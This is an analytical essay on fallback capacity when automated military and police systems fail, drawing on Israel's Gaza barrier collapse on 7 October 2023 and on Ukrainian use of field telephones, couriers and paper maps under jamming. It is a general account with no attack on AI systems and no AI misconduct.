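# Human and manual fallback when automated armies and police fail

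## What fallback capacity is and when a force needs it

Fallback capacity is the people, skills, procedures and equipment needed to do a task when the automated system fails. An army brigade uses it when its satellite link goes down and a soldier on a motorcycle carries its orders on paper. So does an emergency dispatcher who writes addresses on cards because the dispatch software has crashed. Armies and police have long kept some fallback capacity. But machines now handle more of their ordinary work, so people get less practice at doing it by hand, and budget officials see less reason to pay for people who can.

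An automated force is a military or police force in which machines and software do much of the work of watching, deciding or using force. A force that automates nearly all of its watching fits this definition even if it leaves every shot and arrest to a person.

### How far armies and police have automated

No country has a fully automated army or police force. Ukraine's army has probably gone furthest towards automation, largely because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported frontline units at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and sectors where at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields do much of the remaining work. Ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, all of them supply runs or evacuations, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Ukraine’s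 ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

Robots also attack, with mixed results. In *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), a Ukrainian commander says his unit took a Russian position in summer 2025 with ground robots and drones and no infantry. He calls it a first, which is hard to check. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, also quoted there, doubts that such machines can hold the ground they take. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, November 2026) describes a larger attempt, which Russian drones defeated.

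*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that human operators still make the lethal decisions and that most ground robots need a person to steer them at least part of the way. It reported two or three robots for every 30 soldiers. That ratio is probably out of date, because monthly missions have more than tripled since then. It is also hard for outsiders to verify that a human decides. Public information often doesn't show how far a person took part in a given attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

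Police have automated some of their watching and almost none of their force. By February 2026 more than 1,000 US public safety agencies held the federal waivers they need to send drones to emergency calls, according to a count by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*. Newer models take off by themselves from a rooftop dock, and one operator can oversee several. But a drone "cannot make an arrest", as a defence lawyer told Fernández, in *Called 911?*

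In Cincinnati, drones do some of the work of patrol officers. The police department's 25 drones cover about 90% of the city, and its chief of staff says that 21% of the time they let the department call off an officer who would otherwise have gone. Some of the drone operators are officers the department moved off patrol. The figures come from Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, an account of a conference session that the drone maker Skydio sponsored, so they probably show the technology at its best.

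Evidence about the breakdown of an automated force therefore has to come from partial analogues, in which a force automated one task, such as watching a border or logging emergency calls, and the machine then failed. These cases can be quite informative about the task, but they are weaker evidence about a whole force. In nearly all of them, a large human organisation was still in place when the machine failed, and a fully automated force would not have one unless somebody had deliberately kept it.

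### The four parts of a fallback

A working fallback needs people, practised skills, written procedures, and equipment that works without the network. If any one is missing, the other three are of little use.

People are the hardest part of fallback capacity to provide, and they have to be available when the machine fails. In Ukraine, robots make up for a shortage of infantry, so the infantry can't also serve as the reserve for the robots.

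The loss of skill is harder to notice. Beemer wrote *Armor in a Space-Contested Environment* (2025) as a space officer at the National Training Center, the US Army's large exercise ground in the California desert. An Army handbook of 2018 had listed the mistakes brigades made when they lost satellite services, including neglecting encryption and reporting interference carelessly. In 2024 all nine final reviews of brigades that trained at the centre made nearly identical recommendations, and some units repeated their own mistakes a year later. Practice seems to help. One brigade trained against live jammers before its 2025 exercise, then kept its communications going through 108 hours of interference in ten days of mock battle. This is only one brigade, however, and Beemer had helped teach its staff. She lists old skills: reading a map, walking by compass, drawing battle graphics by hand,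 and using field telephones and runners.

Procedure covers who may order the switch to manual work and how the recipient can tell a real order from a forged one. For example, the Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), part of an imagined scenario about a US division in Lithuania, requires a paper order to carry the unit's stamp or an ink signature. The runner must also log each person who handles the order.

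A fallback plan can also rely on equipment that units don't have. In *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*, Bradley and Almanza, two officers of the US Army's III Armored Corps, give the example of a corps that names a radio as its backup before its divisions have received it.

### Degraded mode and the PACE plan

A degraded mode is a planned way of working without part of the system, such as satellite navigation or data links. The force accepts that it will be slower or less precise, and decides beforehand what it will give up. One plan rarely covers everything. *Denied, Degraded, Disrupted* (Coffey, Rousseau and Mudge, 2018) reports that a standard US infantry brigade has more than 2,500 pieces of equipment that depend on space, and recommends separate plans for tracking friendly units, finding targets, hitting them and checking the damage.

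A degraded mode need not involve people. Some Ukrainian attack drones carry a camera and a small computer that take over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming (drowning out the radio signal) often cuts the pilot's link. A force that keeps losing its links can therefore either train people to work without them or let the machine do more alone. The second option may well produce a better weapon, but it does nothing to build the human fallback.

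For communications, the usual form of a degraded mode is the PACE plan, an ordered list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means. Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) gives a textbook version, which is easy to follow for an infantry company that reports to its battalion:

1. **Primary.** The company talks over secure FM radio.
2. **Alternate.** If the radio fails, the operator makes a satellite call.
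3. **Contingency.** If the satellite fails too, he turns to high-frequency (HF) radio, which can reach beyond the horizon without a satellite but takes more skill to set up.
4. **Emergency.** If nothing gets through, the company flashes an infrared strobe light or sends a runner with a written message.

Each step down a PACE plan takes more work. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), guidance for civilian responders from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shows this with an ordinary message. An email arrives ready to use, but someone has to write down a phone call and then type it into a computer. A step further down, the sender may need to write the message out and hand it to somebody else to transmit. A unit down to the last method in its plan can still give orders, but only a few short ones.

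Both ends also have to switch methods at about the same time, or one will be listening to a channel the other has abandoned. Good plans therefore include triggers for switching. On the card from the Lithuanian scenario, operators check in every 15 minutes, and everyone moves to the alternate after two missed checks in a row. They move to the contingency if the satellite window stays closed for more than 45 minutes, and straight to the emergency step if they lose the satellite and the main military data link together.

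Units find this hard in practice. In early 2024 III Armored Corps went to the California desert to command a division in a large exercise, and one network component failed at corps level. Bradley and Almanza write that the corps then had no voice, no data and no backup for four days, although nobody was shooting at it. They blame plans that staffs write only to meet a requirement, too little practice with the lower steps, and a habit of running every step through a single network. The plan they print for the corps's artillery data goes from a secure internet to a satellite and mesh radio, then to HF radio, and ends with software on vehicle computers that picks among several satellite and internet routes. None of the steps uses a runner with a written message. That's understandable for artillery, where targets move faster than runners, but it means even the last resort depends on electronics.

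### Common-mode failure

The single network illustrates common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many units at once because they share software, a supplier, a signal or a design. The arithmetic shows how much this weakens a backup.

If two units are each out of action 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be out at once 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), or less than one day a year.

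If half of each unit's failures come from a shared cause, that cause disables both units 2.5% of the time. During the other 97.5%, each unit fails on its own with a probability of 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 2.56%, so both fail by coincidence 0.975 × 0.0256² ≈ 0.06% of the time. In total, both units are down about 2.6% of the time, or more than nine days a year. That is about ten times as often as if their failures were independent, even though each unit is as reliable as before.

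Extra copies hardly help, while a clumsy fallback that escapes the shared cause helps a lot:

| Arrangement | Share of time when everything is out |
|---|---|
| One machine unit | 5% |
| Two machine units, independent | 0.25% |
| Two machine units, half of failures shared | 2.6% |
| Three machine units, half of failures shared | 2.5% |
| One machine unit and a human unit that fails 20% of the time, nothing shared | 1% |
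| Two machine units, half of failures shared, and that same human unit | 0.5% |

The human unit in the table fails four times as often as a machine, but it is still a better backup for the first machine than a second machine is, because the second machine has also stopped in about half the cases where the first has. Even a human unit that failed half the time would do slightly better than the second machine (0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%).

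These percentages are illustrations, and the true ones are hard to measure. The shared part is probably larger in war than in peacetime, because an enemy looks for it. Kostiuk and colleagues list dependence on a single satellite provider among Ukraine's main weaknesses. Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, told a conference in August 2026 that step-by-step PACE plans "are dead", since an opponent can jam many radio bands at once. According to Breaking Defense, his remedy is a mesh that automatically splits each message and sends the pieces over several media simultaneously.

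McFarlane's objection is strong against the first three steps of the textbook plan, which all involve transmitting, but it doesn't apply to the runner, who emits no signal. His mesh would be harder to jam than any single radio, but if all its paths depend on the same routing software, a fault in that software could disable them all. The mesh therefore looks more like a better primary system than a fallback.

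Human units can also fail from the same causes as machines. A rifle company may stop on the same day as the robots if it gets its orders through the same satellite or its fuel through the same logistics software. The Modern War Institute's *Prologue* to the Lithuanian scenario gives an officer the rule "Two paths make one, one path makes none", which holds only if the paths are separate.

A force needs a human fallback for a task when a single cause could stop all the machines that do it and the task can't wait for repairs. It can do without one for many other tasks. If one supply robot breaks down, for example, another can make the run.

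### Insurance and restraint

There are two different arguments for keeping human units. The first is insurance, meaning that people can do the work when the machines break down. Jamming, outages and crashes test this claim by showing whether the work still got done. The second is restraint. People ordered to use force can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do with them. This limit is known as the human check, and the evidence for it comes from cases where soldiers or police refused orders, or carried them out so slowly that the effect was the same.

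A unit can provide either without the other. The dispatcher with her cards protects a city against a software crash but doesn't restrain anyone. A guard regiment that a president has picked for its loyalty might fight very well without a network and still never refuse his orders.

The two also require people at different times. Insurance requires them when the machines are down. A refusal matters only if the ruler can't get the job done without the people refusing, and while the machines work, he can send those instead. A human reserve kept purely as a fallback would therefore have a veto only during breakdowns, or about nine days a year for the pair of machine units with a shared cause of failure.

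Keeping a human at the controls doesn't ensure that anyone will refuse a ruler's orders, because automation also reduces the number of people whose cooperation he needs. Thirty drone pilots who will do anything are much easier to find than a thousand such riflemen. The ruler also has a reason not to fund a fallback unit that might refuse, since he would see refusal as one more way for it to fail.

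## Israel's Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel guarded its Gaza border with sensors and remotely operated guns, and kept few troops behind them. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that governed Gaza, broke through in a morning. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

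The fullest record of the day comes from the Israeli army's own inquiries, most of which it published from February 2025. They are strong on events because investigators had the radio traffic and camera footage of much of the fighting. They are weaker on blame, since the army was investigating itself and serving officers led some of the inquiries. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had meanwhile blocked an independent state commission.

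### What was automatic and what was not

Israel announced the barrier's completion on 7 December 2021, after three and a half years of building. It cost 3.5 billion shekels ($1.1 billion), according to World Israel News' *Israel completes anti-tunnel border wall with Gaza* (2021). It is 65 kilometres long, with a fence more than 6 metres high and an underground concrete wall with sensors to stop tunnels. Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier* also describes hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, and a sea barrier with its own remotely controlled weapon. The barrier's command and control rooms, listed in Savir's *After more than three years of construction, Israel completes smart border barrier* (2021), turned out to be its weak point.

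The gun towers are older than the barrier. StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008) describes an unmanned armoured tower with cameras and a 12.7 mm machine gun under a cover. When an intruder appears, a soldier at a central post opens the top of the tower and brings out the gun. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* misleadingly calls these guns automated. The detection was automated, but Wagner (2024) describes the machine guns as remote-controlled.

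| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Detecting movement or digging, and raising an alert | Sensors and radar, automatically |
| Watching the cameras and judging an alert | Soldiers in a control room |
| Bringing out a tower's gun and firing it | A soldier in a control room |
| Going to the fence to check an alert, or to fight | Patrols, infantry and tank crews |

Automatic detection therefore reduced the need for lookouts but still made work for patrols. The State Comptroller of Israel's *The Operational Routine in Border Protection Within the Northern Command* (2025) reports that on the Lebanese border in July 2023, fence alerts came in throughout the day, sometimes as many as ten in a night, and soldiers had to go out and check each one. The auditors warned that so many false alarms could wear down the soldiers' vigilance. The Lebanese border had an older fence, so the numbers may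 not carry over to Gaza, but soldiers there also had to check alerts in person.

### The garrison

On the morning of the attack, 671 soldiers in 14 companies held the Gaza sector, with crews for 14 tanks, according to Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, an account of the inquiry into the army's Operations Directorate and related reviews. That is an average of about ten soldiers per kilometre of border. Middle East Eye, citing Israeli security sources, puts the number of soldiers at 767. One of the sector's emergency reserve battalions was training in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country.

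The inquiries agree that the garrison had shrunk, though it is unclear by how much, and press accounts of them differ on why. Zitun reports that the army reduced its troops because it was confident in the barrier. Israel National News reports that troop numbers fell "due to constraints" and that commanders still trusted the barrier too much. In this second account, the barrier made an existing shortage of soldiers look safe. That is closer to Ukraine's position today, and probably harder to guard against, since nobody has to decide that machines can replace people.

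About 1,175 attackers crossed into Israel in the first half hour, under a barrage of some 1,400 rockets and mortar shells. By noon, according to Ynet, around 5,500 had entered through 114 breaches.

### How the lookouts lost the border

Hamas used drones to attack the surveillance and communications equipment and the remotely operated guns, so in many places soldiers watching from a distance could not see what was happening. The Middle East Institute points out that remote operation, the guns' main advantage, also let an enemy destroy them without facing a soldier.

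Some of the equipment, however, kept working after the attackers had crossed the fence. At the Nahal Oz army base, less than a kilometre from Gaza, a lookout reported the first group of attackers at 6:31, before it had breached the fence, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, on the inquiry into the base. By 6:42 the lookouts' platoon commander, Captain Shir Eilat, had told all forces where the attackers and the Israeli units were. Ynet's *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists* describes a lookout at another base who used a remotely operated machine gun to kill attackers as they fled in a stolen Humvee.

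Nahal Oz permanently lost its control room. The builders had protected it against rockets and mortars but not against attackers on foot, and it had a single fire extinguisher. Attackers breached the base's defences at about 7:08. At noon they set fire to the command post and the room next to it, where 22 soldiers were sheltering. Most of the soldiers died. Hamas killed 53 soldiers at the base, 16 of them lookouts.

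The same base also housed infantry and tank crews who were supposed to respond to the lookouts' reports. Because they shared a base, one assault struck both the people who ran the sensors and the people who would have had to manage without them, a common-mode failure. The inquiry recommended that units stop sharing bases.

Senior commanders also lost track of what was happening at the border. According to The Jerusalem Post, army headquarters knew of only about 40% of the penetrations by 7:30, an hour into the attack, and 60% by 10:00. Generals kept asking for information from the commander of the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, while his own headquarters was under attack. None of his superiors had considered that he might know as little as they did.

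### What the soldiers could do

The Nahal Oz base had 162 soldiers that morning, and its 81 fighters outnumbered the first wave of 65 attackers. But only one soldier was guarding the whole base, and the standby unit was a platoon commander and three soldiers. The watchtowers were empty and the machine guns were in a locked store.

The soldiers were also out of practice at defending against a ground attack. Israeli border troops used to stand ready for an attack every dawn, but the army had cut this routine back to command posts, standby platoons and the sector patrol. "Purple rain" had once been a code for mortar fire that might precede a ground assault, and soldiers who heard it went to their firing positions. By 2023 most soldiers took it for a rocket warning and went to a shelter. A video from 6:30 a.m. shows infantrymen laughing in a shelter, some still in their sleepwear. Four months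 earlier, the infantry battalion had practised for a raid on a neighbouring outpost, but it had never practised for an attack on the base.

Two tank crews, whom nobody had put on standby, reached their tanks at about 6:46 and killed several attackers at the edge of the base. They then drove towards the border, and the base fell at 8:54. The crews had been trained to get to the fence as fast as possible, a procedure designed for an enemy still on the other side.

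Elsewhere, trained crews with working equipment helped hold back the attackers. Female tank crews who normally guarded the Egyptian border arrived at about 7:30 and kept two Hamas battalions out of the communities around Kerem Shalom, according to Ynet's account of the Operations Directorate inquiry. The army's Southern Command estimates that its outnumbered forces killed about 600 attackers that morning.

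### The local guard squads

The standby squads were the next fallback after the soldiers. These are groups of armed residents who defend a village or town until troops arrive, and each works with a local security coordinator. The squads were very low-tech and needed little more than local people with rifles.

Many squad members didn't have rifles. After a series of thefts, the army had told them to fix their weapons to a wall at home or leave them in an armoury, and armouries became the usual choice. One squad member testified to having a radio, a flak jacket and magazines "but I didn't have a gun", The Jerusalem Post reported. In the town of Sderot, 22 squad members were at home without automatic rifles. City officials had voluntarily handed the weapons to the army, and nobody had told the mayor, according to Ynet.

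At Kibbutz Nahal Oz, the farming community near the base, the coordinator had both the key and the code to the armoury, but he wrongly assumed that the code panel would not work because the power was out. Testing the door with the power off beforehand would have shown whether it opened. Sixteen squad members never mobilised. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the army's inquiry concluded they "could have stopped the other waves". That judgement deserves some weight, since the army had endorsed the central armoury. According to Ynet, the power cut also disabled the kibbutz's security cameras, which had no backup generator.

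Squads that obtained weapons could delay the attackers. The Times of Israel's *IDF's probes into Oct. 7* reports that Kibbutz Gevim had only five rifles outside its armoury when the alarm came, but the residents' defence averted a massacre. The strength of the attack varied from place to place, so Gevim doesn't prove that five rifles would have been enough elsewhere. At Kibbutz Be'eri, residents fought almost alone for seven hours. The Times of Israel's *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone* describes troops gathering outside, some waiting for their commanders, while the fighting continued inside.

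An anonymous source familiar with the area's security arrangements says in JNS's *Concern at reduced IDF presence near Gaza Strip* that the barrier weakened the squads. He recalls officials telling him before the war that with the smart fence "you don't need standby squads or anything". He had campaigned against cuts to the squads, so he had a stake in the dispute. The thefts are enough to explain why the rifles were locked up, though officials who expected to need the squads might have dealt with the thefts faster.

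### Technology, intelligence, the holiday and the West Bank

Israelis have offered at least four explanations for the collapse, one of which is failed intelligence. An army review panel of experts under retired Major General Sami Turgeman examined 25 of the inquiries and in November 2025 named six main causes, led by intelligence, conceptual and operational failures, according to Lappin. Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022 but treated it as an idea for the future. Ynet's *Can you guarantee it won't happen again?* quotes Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, who commanded the Gaza Division, as saying that "the real failure was intelligence, not our response", an explanation that favours him.

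The intelligence failure explains why nobody reinforced the border on 6 October, but a base within sight of Gaza should still have had more than one sentry. The fallback depended on advance warning, when it should have been able to work without it.

Southern Command's worst case was a raid by about 70 attackers at two places. Against such a raid, the barrier, 671 soldiers and a few squads with their rifles locked away might well have been enough. But commanders judged the barrier, the garrison and the reserves against that same estimate, so the error weakened all three and did more damage than a missed warning.

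The attack fell on a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, when Nahal Oz had about half its weekday strength under a leave policy that the General Staff had adopted five years earlier. The reduction was predictable, and Hamas knew about it. According to JNS, Hamas's plan for the base recommended attacking on weekends and holidays. Hamas had earlier intended to attack during the High Holidays of 2022 and at Passover in 2023. But even at half strength, the base had more fighters than the first wave of attackers, so leave is at most part of the explanation.

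The claim that troops had moved to the West Bank is broadly true. The inquiries found that the army had shifted resources away from Gaza to the West Bank and the north. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu had ordered it to concentrate on Iran, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and the West Bank. At 8:00 on the day of the attack, headquarters decided to rush two-thirds of the West Bank Division's security forces south, so there were clearly many troops in the West Bank available to move. It isn't known how many of them would otherwise have been at the Gaza border.

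According to Israel National News' account of the inquiries, the barrier was meant to help troops control mass demonstrations and disrupt small infiltrations. It was never meant to stop an invasion. The army's error was to keep a garrison that made sense only if the barrier could do more than it was designed to do. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports a separate charge, that the security services trusted technology over human sources when gathering intelligence. Both charges may be right, but only the one about the garrison concerns fallback capacity.

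The four explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Underestimating Hamas made it seem safe to send troops elsewhere and let half a base go home, and the barrier made it seem safer still. Better intelligence would probably have saved the most lives, since even a few hours' notice would have brought soldiers to the border. But a force can decide how many people are awake and armed at dawn, even though it can't count on having good intelligence.

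### Would a larger garrison have held?

Doubling the garrison would have put about 1,340 soldiers against the 1,175 attackers of the first half hour. On paper that looks like a defence that could hold. Three episodes in the inquiries suggest that it might not have:

- The 81 fighters at Nahal Oz outnumbered the first wave, and the base fell anyway.
- About 35 attackers pinned down 33 armed soldiers at another camp and controlled it for hours, according to Ynet's *IDF base captured for hours*. Most of the soldiers had taken shelter in the dining hall when the sirens sounded.
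- At Zikim, on the coast, soldiers outnumbered the men who landed from the sea, and retreated. Those attackers went on to kill 17 people, as The Jerusalem Post recounts.

If Israel had posted more soldiers in the same state of readiness, most of the extra soldiers would have been in shelters too. A garrison of the same size, in position at dawn with machine guns in the towers, would probably have done better than one twice as large and asleep. The Ukrainian front supports this. Its thinnest sectors have far fewer soldiers per kilometre than Israel had, but those soldiers expect an attack at any hour and have minefields and armed drones in front of them.

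There is still a good case that more troops would have helped. Attackers struck dozens of places at once, so units that might have helped their neighbours were defending themselves. Hamas fighters at road junctions killed or delayed many of the reinforcements, and help reached Kibbutz Nir Oz only after the attackers had left. A larger, ready garrison could have held more bases for longer, including the control rooms that headquarters needed to send help to the right places. It probably couldn't have stopped 5,500 people from breaking through somewhere along the barrier.

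Hamas would also have taken the extra troops into account. It had studied soldiers' social media posts, flown drones over the base and worked out that a tank would need 15 minutes to get there. It might have responded to a stronger garrison by waiting, bringing more men or dropping the plan. The inquiry into the Operations Directorate avoided the question by judging the deployment reasonable, given that nobody had considered a large invasion realistic.

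### What Israel has changed

The clearest change is in weapons storage. All Israel News reported that the army decided to give 10,000 reservists, most of them volunteers aged 40 to 60, a rifle, magazines, a vest and a helmet each, all kept in a safe at home. It also reported that the Defence Ministry ordered new rifles for community squads for about 100 million shekels ($31 million). The army says it has larger forces on the Gaza border than before the attack, and by early 2026 it also had troops inside Gaza.

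The number of guards in the communities rose after the attack but has since fallen. For 2026, the government cut the planned number of reservists on duty from 60,000 to 40,000. Communities 4 to 7 kilometres from Gaza went down to three reservists each, plus a coordinator and a deputy, according to Ynet's *Fewer IDF guards, open gates*. The squad in Yated, a village Hamas entered in 2023, stopped guarding the gate on 31 December 2025.

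The army says that the squads have as many members and weapons as before, and that only the number of paid duty days has fallen. A security official in Mivtahim, another of these villages, replied that members without duty days have no obligation to be available. Both statements can be true, and together they describe hollowing, in which a unit loses real ability but still exists on paper. Harel Knafo, a reserve brigadier general, told JNS that the risk was reasonable because Hamas was weaker and the army stood between it and the villages. He may be right about the present danger, but the squads exist in case such an assessment is wrong.

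The reductions continued through 2026. i24NEWS's *Tsahal réduit discrètement les effectifs chargés de protéger les localités* reported that a freeze on call-ups prevented soldiers who went on leave from returning to duty, so the number guarding villages fell without any announced cut. In October, Israel National News' *IDF plans major troop reduction in Gaza border communities* (2026) reported a plan to keep permanent reservists only in the communities closest to the border after the elections.

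Israel has continued to spend on border technology. The Jerusalem Post reported an Israeli manufacturer's claim that its new surveillance system, which uses artificial intelligence to detect and track movement, is already in service along the country's borders. A barrier on the eastern border will cost about 5.5 billion shekels ($1.7 billion), according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Construction of the Eastern Border Security Barrier Expands* (2026). That is about 55 times the price of the squads' new rifles. The rifles were the cheap part of the repair, a one-time purchase. The army has to pay for people's time every month, and Israel has been cutting that spending.

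## Wire, runners and paper on the Ukrainian front

While Hamas attacked Israel's border machines on a single morning, both armies in Ukraine have been disabling each other's drones and radios for years, mostly with radio signals. Soldiers have therefore had time to learn which older methods still work. They have gone back to field telephones, couriers and rifles, and have also built drones that need no radio link. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian soldiers, officials and media, who have reason to praise Ukraine's jamming.

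### How electronic warfare works

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to block, deceive or locate an opponent's equipment. The simplest form is jamming, in which a jammer transmits noise on the frequency a drone uses to receive its pilot's commands. The drone loses the commands if the noise reaching it is stronger. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the commands.

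Satellite navigation is even easier to jam, because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up. The signal from an equally powerful jammer 20 kilometres away would be a million times stronger at the receiver than the satellite's. Good receivers can filter out some of the noise. Spoofing gets around such filters by imitating the satellites and supplying false coordinates, so that the drone or missile flies to the wrong place. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia modernised its navigation receivers, and jamming crews then turned to spoofing and to corrupted data packets that overload a receiver.

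Jamming also disrupts guided bombs and shells. *Adapting to the Spectrum* (Mendenhall, Crenshaw and colleagues, 2026), a study by four US officers, lists interference with munitions' final guidance among the reasons the war became an artillery duel along a static front. In Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare*, a Ukrainian jamming crew claims that many more Russian glide bombs would reach its city without its work. Outsiders can't easily check how many bombs fell short because of jamming.

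Russia has invested heavily in this equipment. Mendenhall and colleagues describe 14 systems, mostly from open reports of 2018 and 2020, and warn that they haven't validated the performance claims. Four of them show the range of targets:

| Russian system | What it attacks | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| R-330 Zhitel | Satellite navigation, satellite links and mobile phones | 20–30 km |
| Leer-3, carried on Orlan-10 drones | Mobile phones, to which it can also send false orders by text | Up to 20 km |
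| Krasukha-4 | Aircraft radar, drones and low-orbit satellites | 150–300 km |
| Murmansk-BN | Shortwave radio, the third step of the textbook PACE plan | Up to 5,000 km |

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) estimated that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. Jammers shrank that year from trucks weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms.

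A transmitter also gives away its own position. Two receivers in different places can each measure a signal's direction, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. In 2022 Ukrainian jamming forced Russian troops to fall back on mobile phones and other unsecured links. Ukrainian crews then located the troops by their signals and directed artillery at them, according to Mendenhall and colleagues.

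*Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace* (Turner, 2026) reports that an attack can follow detection in as little as three minutes. NATO hosted this white paper by a US Army captain in February 2026, and the US Army republished it in July. It puts losses in Ukraine at more than 3,000 Motorola radios and 300 Starlink terminals a month. The paper draws on observations from the Ukrainian military, so these figures come from one side. They also don't show how many radios drew fire by transmitting and how many were in a trench or vehicle that the enemy hit for another reason.

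### Field telephones

The TA-57 is a Soviet field telephone from 1957, about the size of a shoebox. Peterson (2022) explains how it works in *Ukraine’s Old School Answers to Russia’s Modern Electronic Warfare Weapons*. The caller turns a crank, which drives a small generator and alerts the person at the other end. The two then talk on battery power. Each telephone comes with spools holding several hundred metres of wire. Because the call travels by wire, jammers can't block it and direction-finders have no radio signal to follow.

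Denys Antipov, who led a Ukrainian platoon in the eastern Donbas region in 2015 and 2016, had to keep a TA-57 ready at all times as a backup for the worst case. His platoon normally used hand-held radios and sometimes mobile phones. By early 2022 soldiers at some front-line positions had reversed this order. They used radios only in emergencies and were not allowed mobile phones.

In 2023, before Ukraine's summer offensive, a mortar team of the 28th Brigade used a wind-up telephone whenever it was about to fire, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*. The team also had satellite links, smartphones and tablets. One soldier thought wire was safest because "it's impossible to listen in". That is nearly true, since an eavesdropper would have to reach the wire and tap it.

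A telephone call is as fast as a radio call once the wire is in place, but the telephone reaches only as far as the wire, which someone has to lay and repair. Hromadske's *Meet the Badass Frontline Signalmen from Eastern Ukraine* follows Ukrainian soldiers who did this work in the Donetsk region. They preferred wire because the enemy can't jam it like a radio, although a single bullet can break it. Nobody seems to have published how many signallers have died repairing lines.

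Wire suits troops who stay where they are. Peterson warned before the full invasion that it might be impractical against advancing tank columns. It also fits badly with another Ukrainian habit that Mendenhall and colleagues describe, firing and moving before the enemy can shoot back. A mortar team that changes position has to find or lay another line.

Russian troops tried using wire during attacks. In August 2024 Colonel Vitalii Sarantsev, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said that jamming had left small Russian assault groups in the north of the Kharkiv region with no other way to communicate. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops in Kharkiv resort to wired communication* reports that the groups carried spools as they advanced and that Ukrainian shelling soon destroyed the wires. The claim comes only from Ukraine and makes Ukrainian jamming look effective. It is still plausible, because jamming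 had also driven Ukrainian soldiers to use wire, and attackers have to lay their wire across ground that the defenders are already shelling.

In *Forget cutting edge, mismatched powers like Ukraine should look to the past*, Johnson, an analyst at the US research institute RAND, argues for using much more wire. He suggests laying parallel lines so that one cut doesn't end the call. Wire also helps in attack, he says, because an army that talks by wire can jam every radio frequency at the front without silencing itself. By his account, Russia couldn't do this in 2022, and its jamming disrupted its own command so badly that it eased off after the first week. The main risk he concedes is that a drone could follow the wires to a headquarters, and he proposes decoy lines to confuse it.

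Ukraine's army still uses field telephones. *Analysis of Switching Equipment in the Communications Networks of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (Kotsiuba, 2026) lists a model called the TA-01, which has tone dialling, a memory for ten numbers and a range of up to 20 kilometres over light field cable. The army's newer communication kits can also connect analogue telephones to its digital network. The battalion kit connects 20 of them through a commercial Cisco router and gateways that turn speech into internet data. If the router fails, all 20 lose their connection to the network. Only telephones wired directly to each other are a fallback for the network, because they work without the router.

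### Couriers and paper maps

In February 2022, before the full invasion, Lieutenant Andriy Mikheychenko told Peterson that Ukraine's army was considering couriers on motorcycles and other light vehicles in case Russia shut down its communications. Johnson writes that Ukraine was readily able to switch to runners and dispatch drivers when the invasion began. He names no units and gives no numbers, so it isn't clear how many orders travelled this way.

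Couriers are too slow for much of what radio does. In the Los Angeles Times article *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024), a Ukrainian eavesdropper hears a coded Russian order to prepare five shells. He immediately warns the targeted unit, seven miles away, giving its soldiers a few minutes to get into their trenches. A messenger on foot would have needed about two hours, which is soon enough to deliver a plan for the next day but too late for that warning.

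Couriers have also become easier to kill. Kostiuk and colleagues write that by 2025 drones were watching every kilometre of the front, soldiers moved in groups of two or three, and any movement over land was deadly. Ukraine now sends robots on thousands of supply runs, partly to keep people off these routes. Motorcycle couriers were a sensible backup in 2022 but are probably a poor one near the front today, though they may still be useful further back.

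There is very little public evidence that Ukrainian units fall back on paper maps, and in the best-documented episode, Ukrainians stopped accepting them. At Hedgehog-25, an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, NATO officers sent runners with paper maps to give target coordinates to a team of Ukrainian drone veterans. The Ukrainians accepted four deliveries, then refused more, according to the Jamestown Foundation. They then showed the NATO officers how to use Delta, Ukraine's software for sharing a live picture of the battlefield.

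The Ukrainians had good reason to refuse. Vehicles move while a runner is on his way, and in three days the team's 29 drone flights "destroyed" seven armoured personnel carriers, a tank and two command posts, among other targets. But Delta worked in this exercise, so the results don't show what the team would have done without it. A force that refuses paper whenever the network is up also gets no practice using paper.

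### Aiming without satellites, and shooting at drones

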